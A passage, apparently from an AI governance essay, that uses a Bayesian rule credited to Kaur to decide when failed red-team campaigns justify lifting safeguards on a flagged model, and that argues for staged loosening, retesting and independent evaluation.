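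The rule for lifting safeguards can follow from p. Kaur shows that a clean result justifies release if it reduces the odds of danger by at least a factor of L × O, where L is how many times worse a miss is than a needless delay and O is the odds of danger beforehand. Suppose a flagged model has a 60 percent chance of having the capability (odds of 1.5) and a miss is nine times as bad as a needless delay. The evidence must then reduce the odds by a factor of at least 13.5. One failed campaign by the skilled team described above reduces them by a factor of nine, which lowers the probability to 14 percent. A second, independent failure lowers it to 1.8 percent, well below the 10 percent at which safeguards become worthwhile. A quiet year under the assumptions at the start of this section would lower the probability only from 60 to 59.8 percent.

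The plan should also prevent precautionary safeguards from becoming permanent because nobody checks them. If a developer says only that it can't rule a capability out, it could commit to having the two teams test the model within a year. If they rule the capability out, the developer can loosen the safeguards in steps, starting with those it can quickly restore. It can tighten a classifier again within hours but can't take back published weights. The developer should retest the model if new tools make the model more capable.

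The developer should not evaluate its own plan, because it benefits from finding either that its safeguards averted many attacks or that expensive restrictions are unnecessary. Kaur argues that better methods can't remove this conflict of interest, and that an independent evaluator should also judge whether the study's design can support its claim. The evaluator therefore needs access to the model with safeguards off, funding that does not depend on its conclusion, and staff who did not work on the original test.
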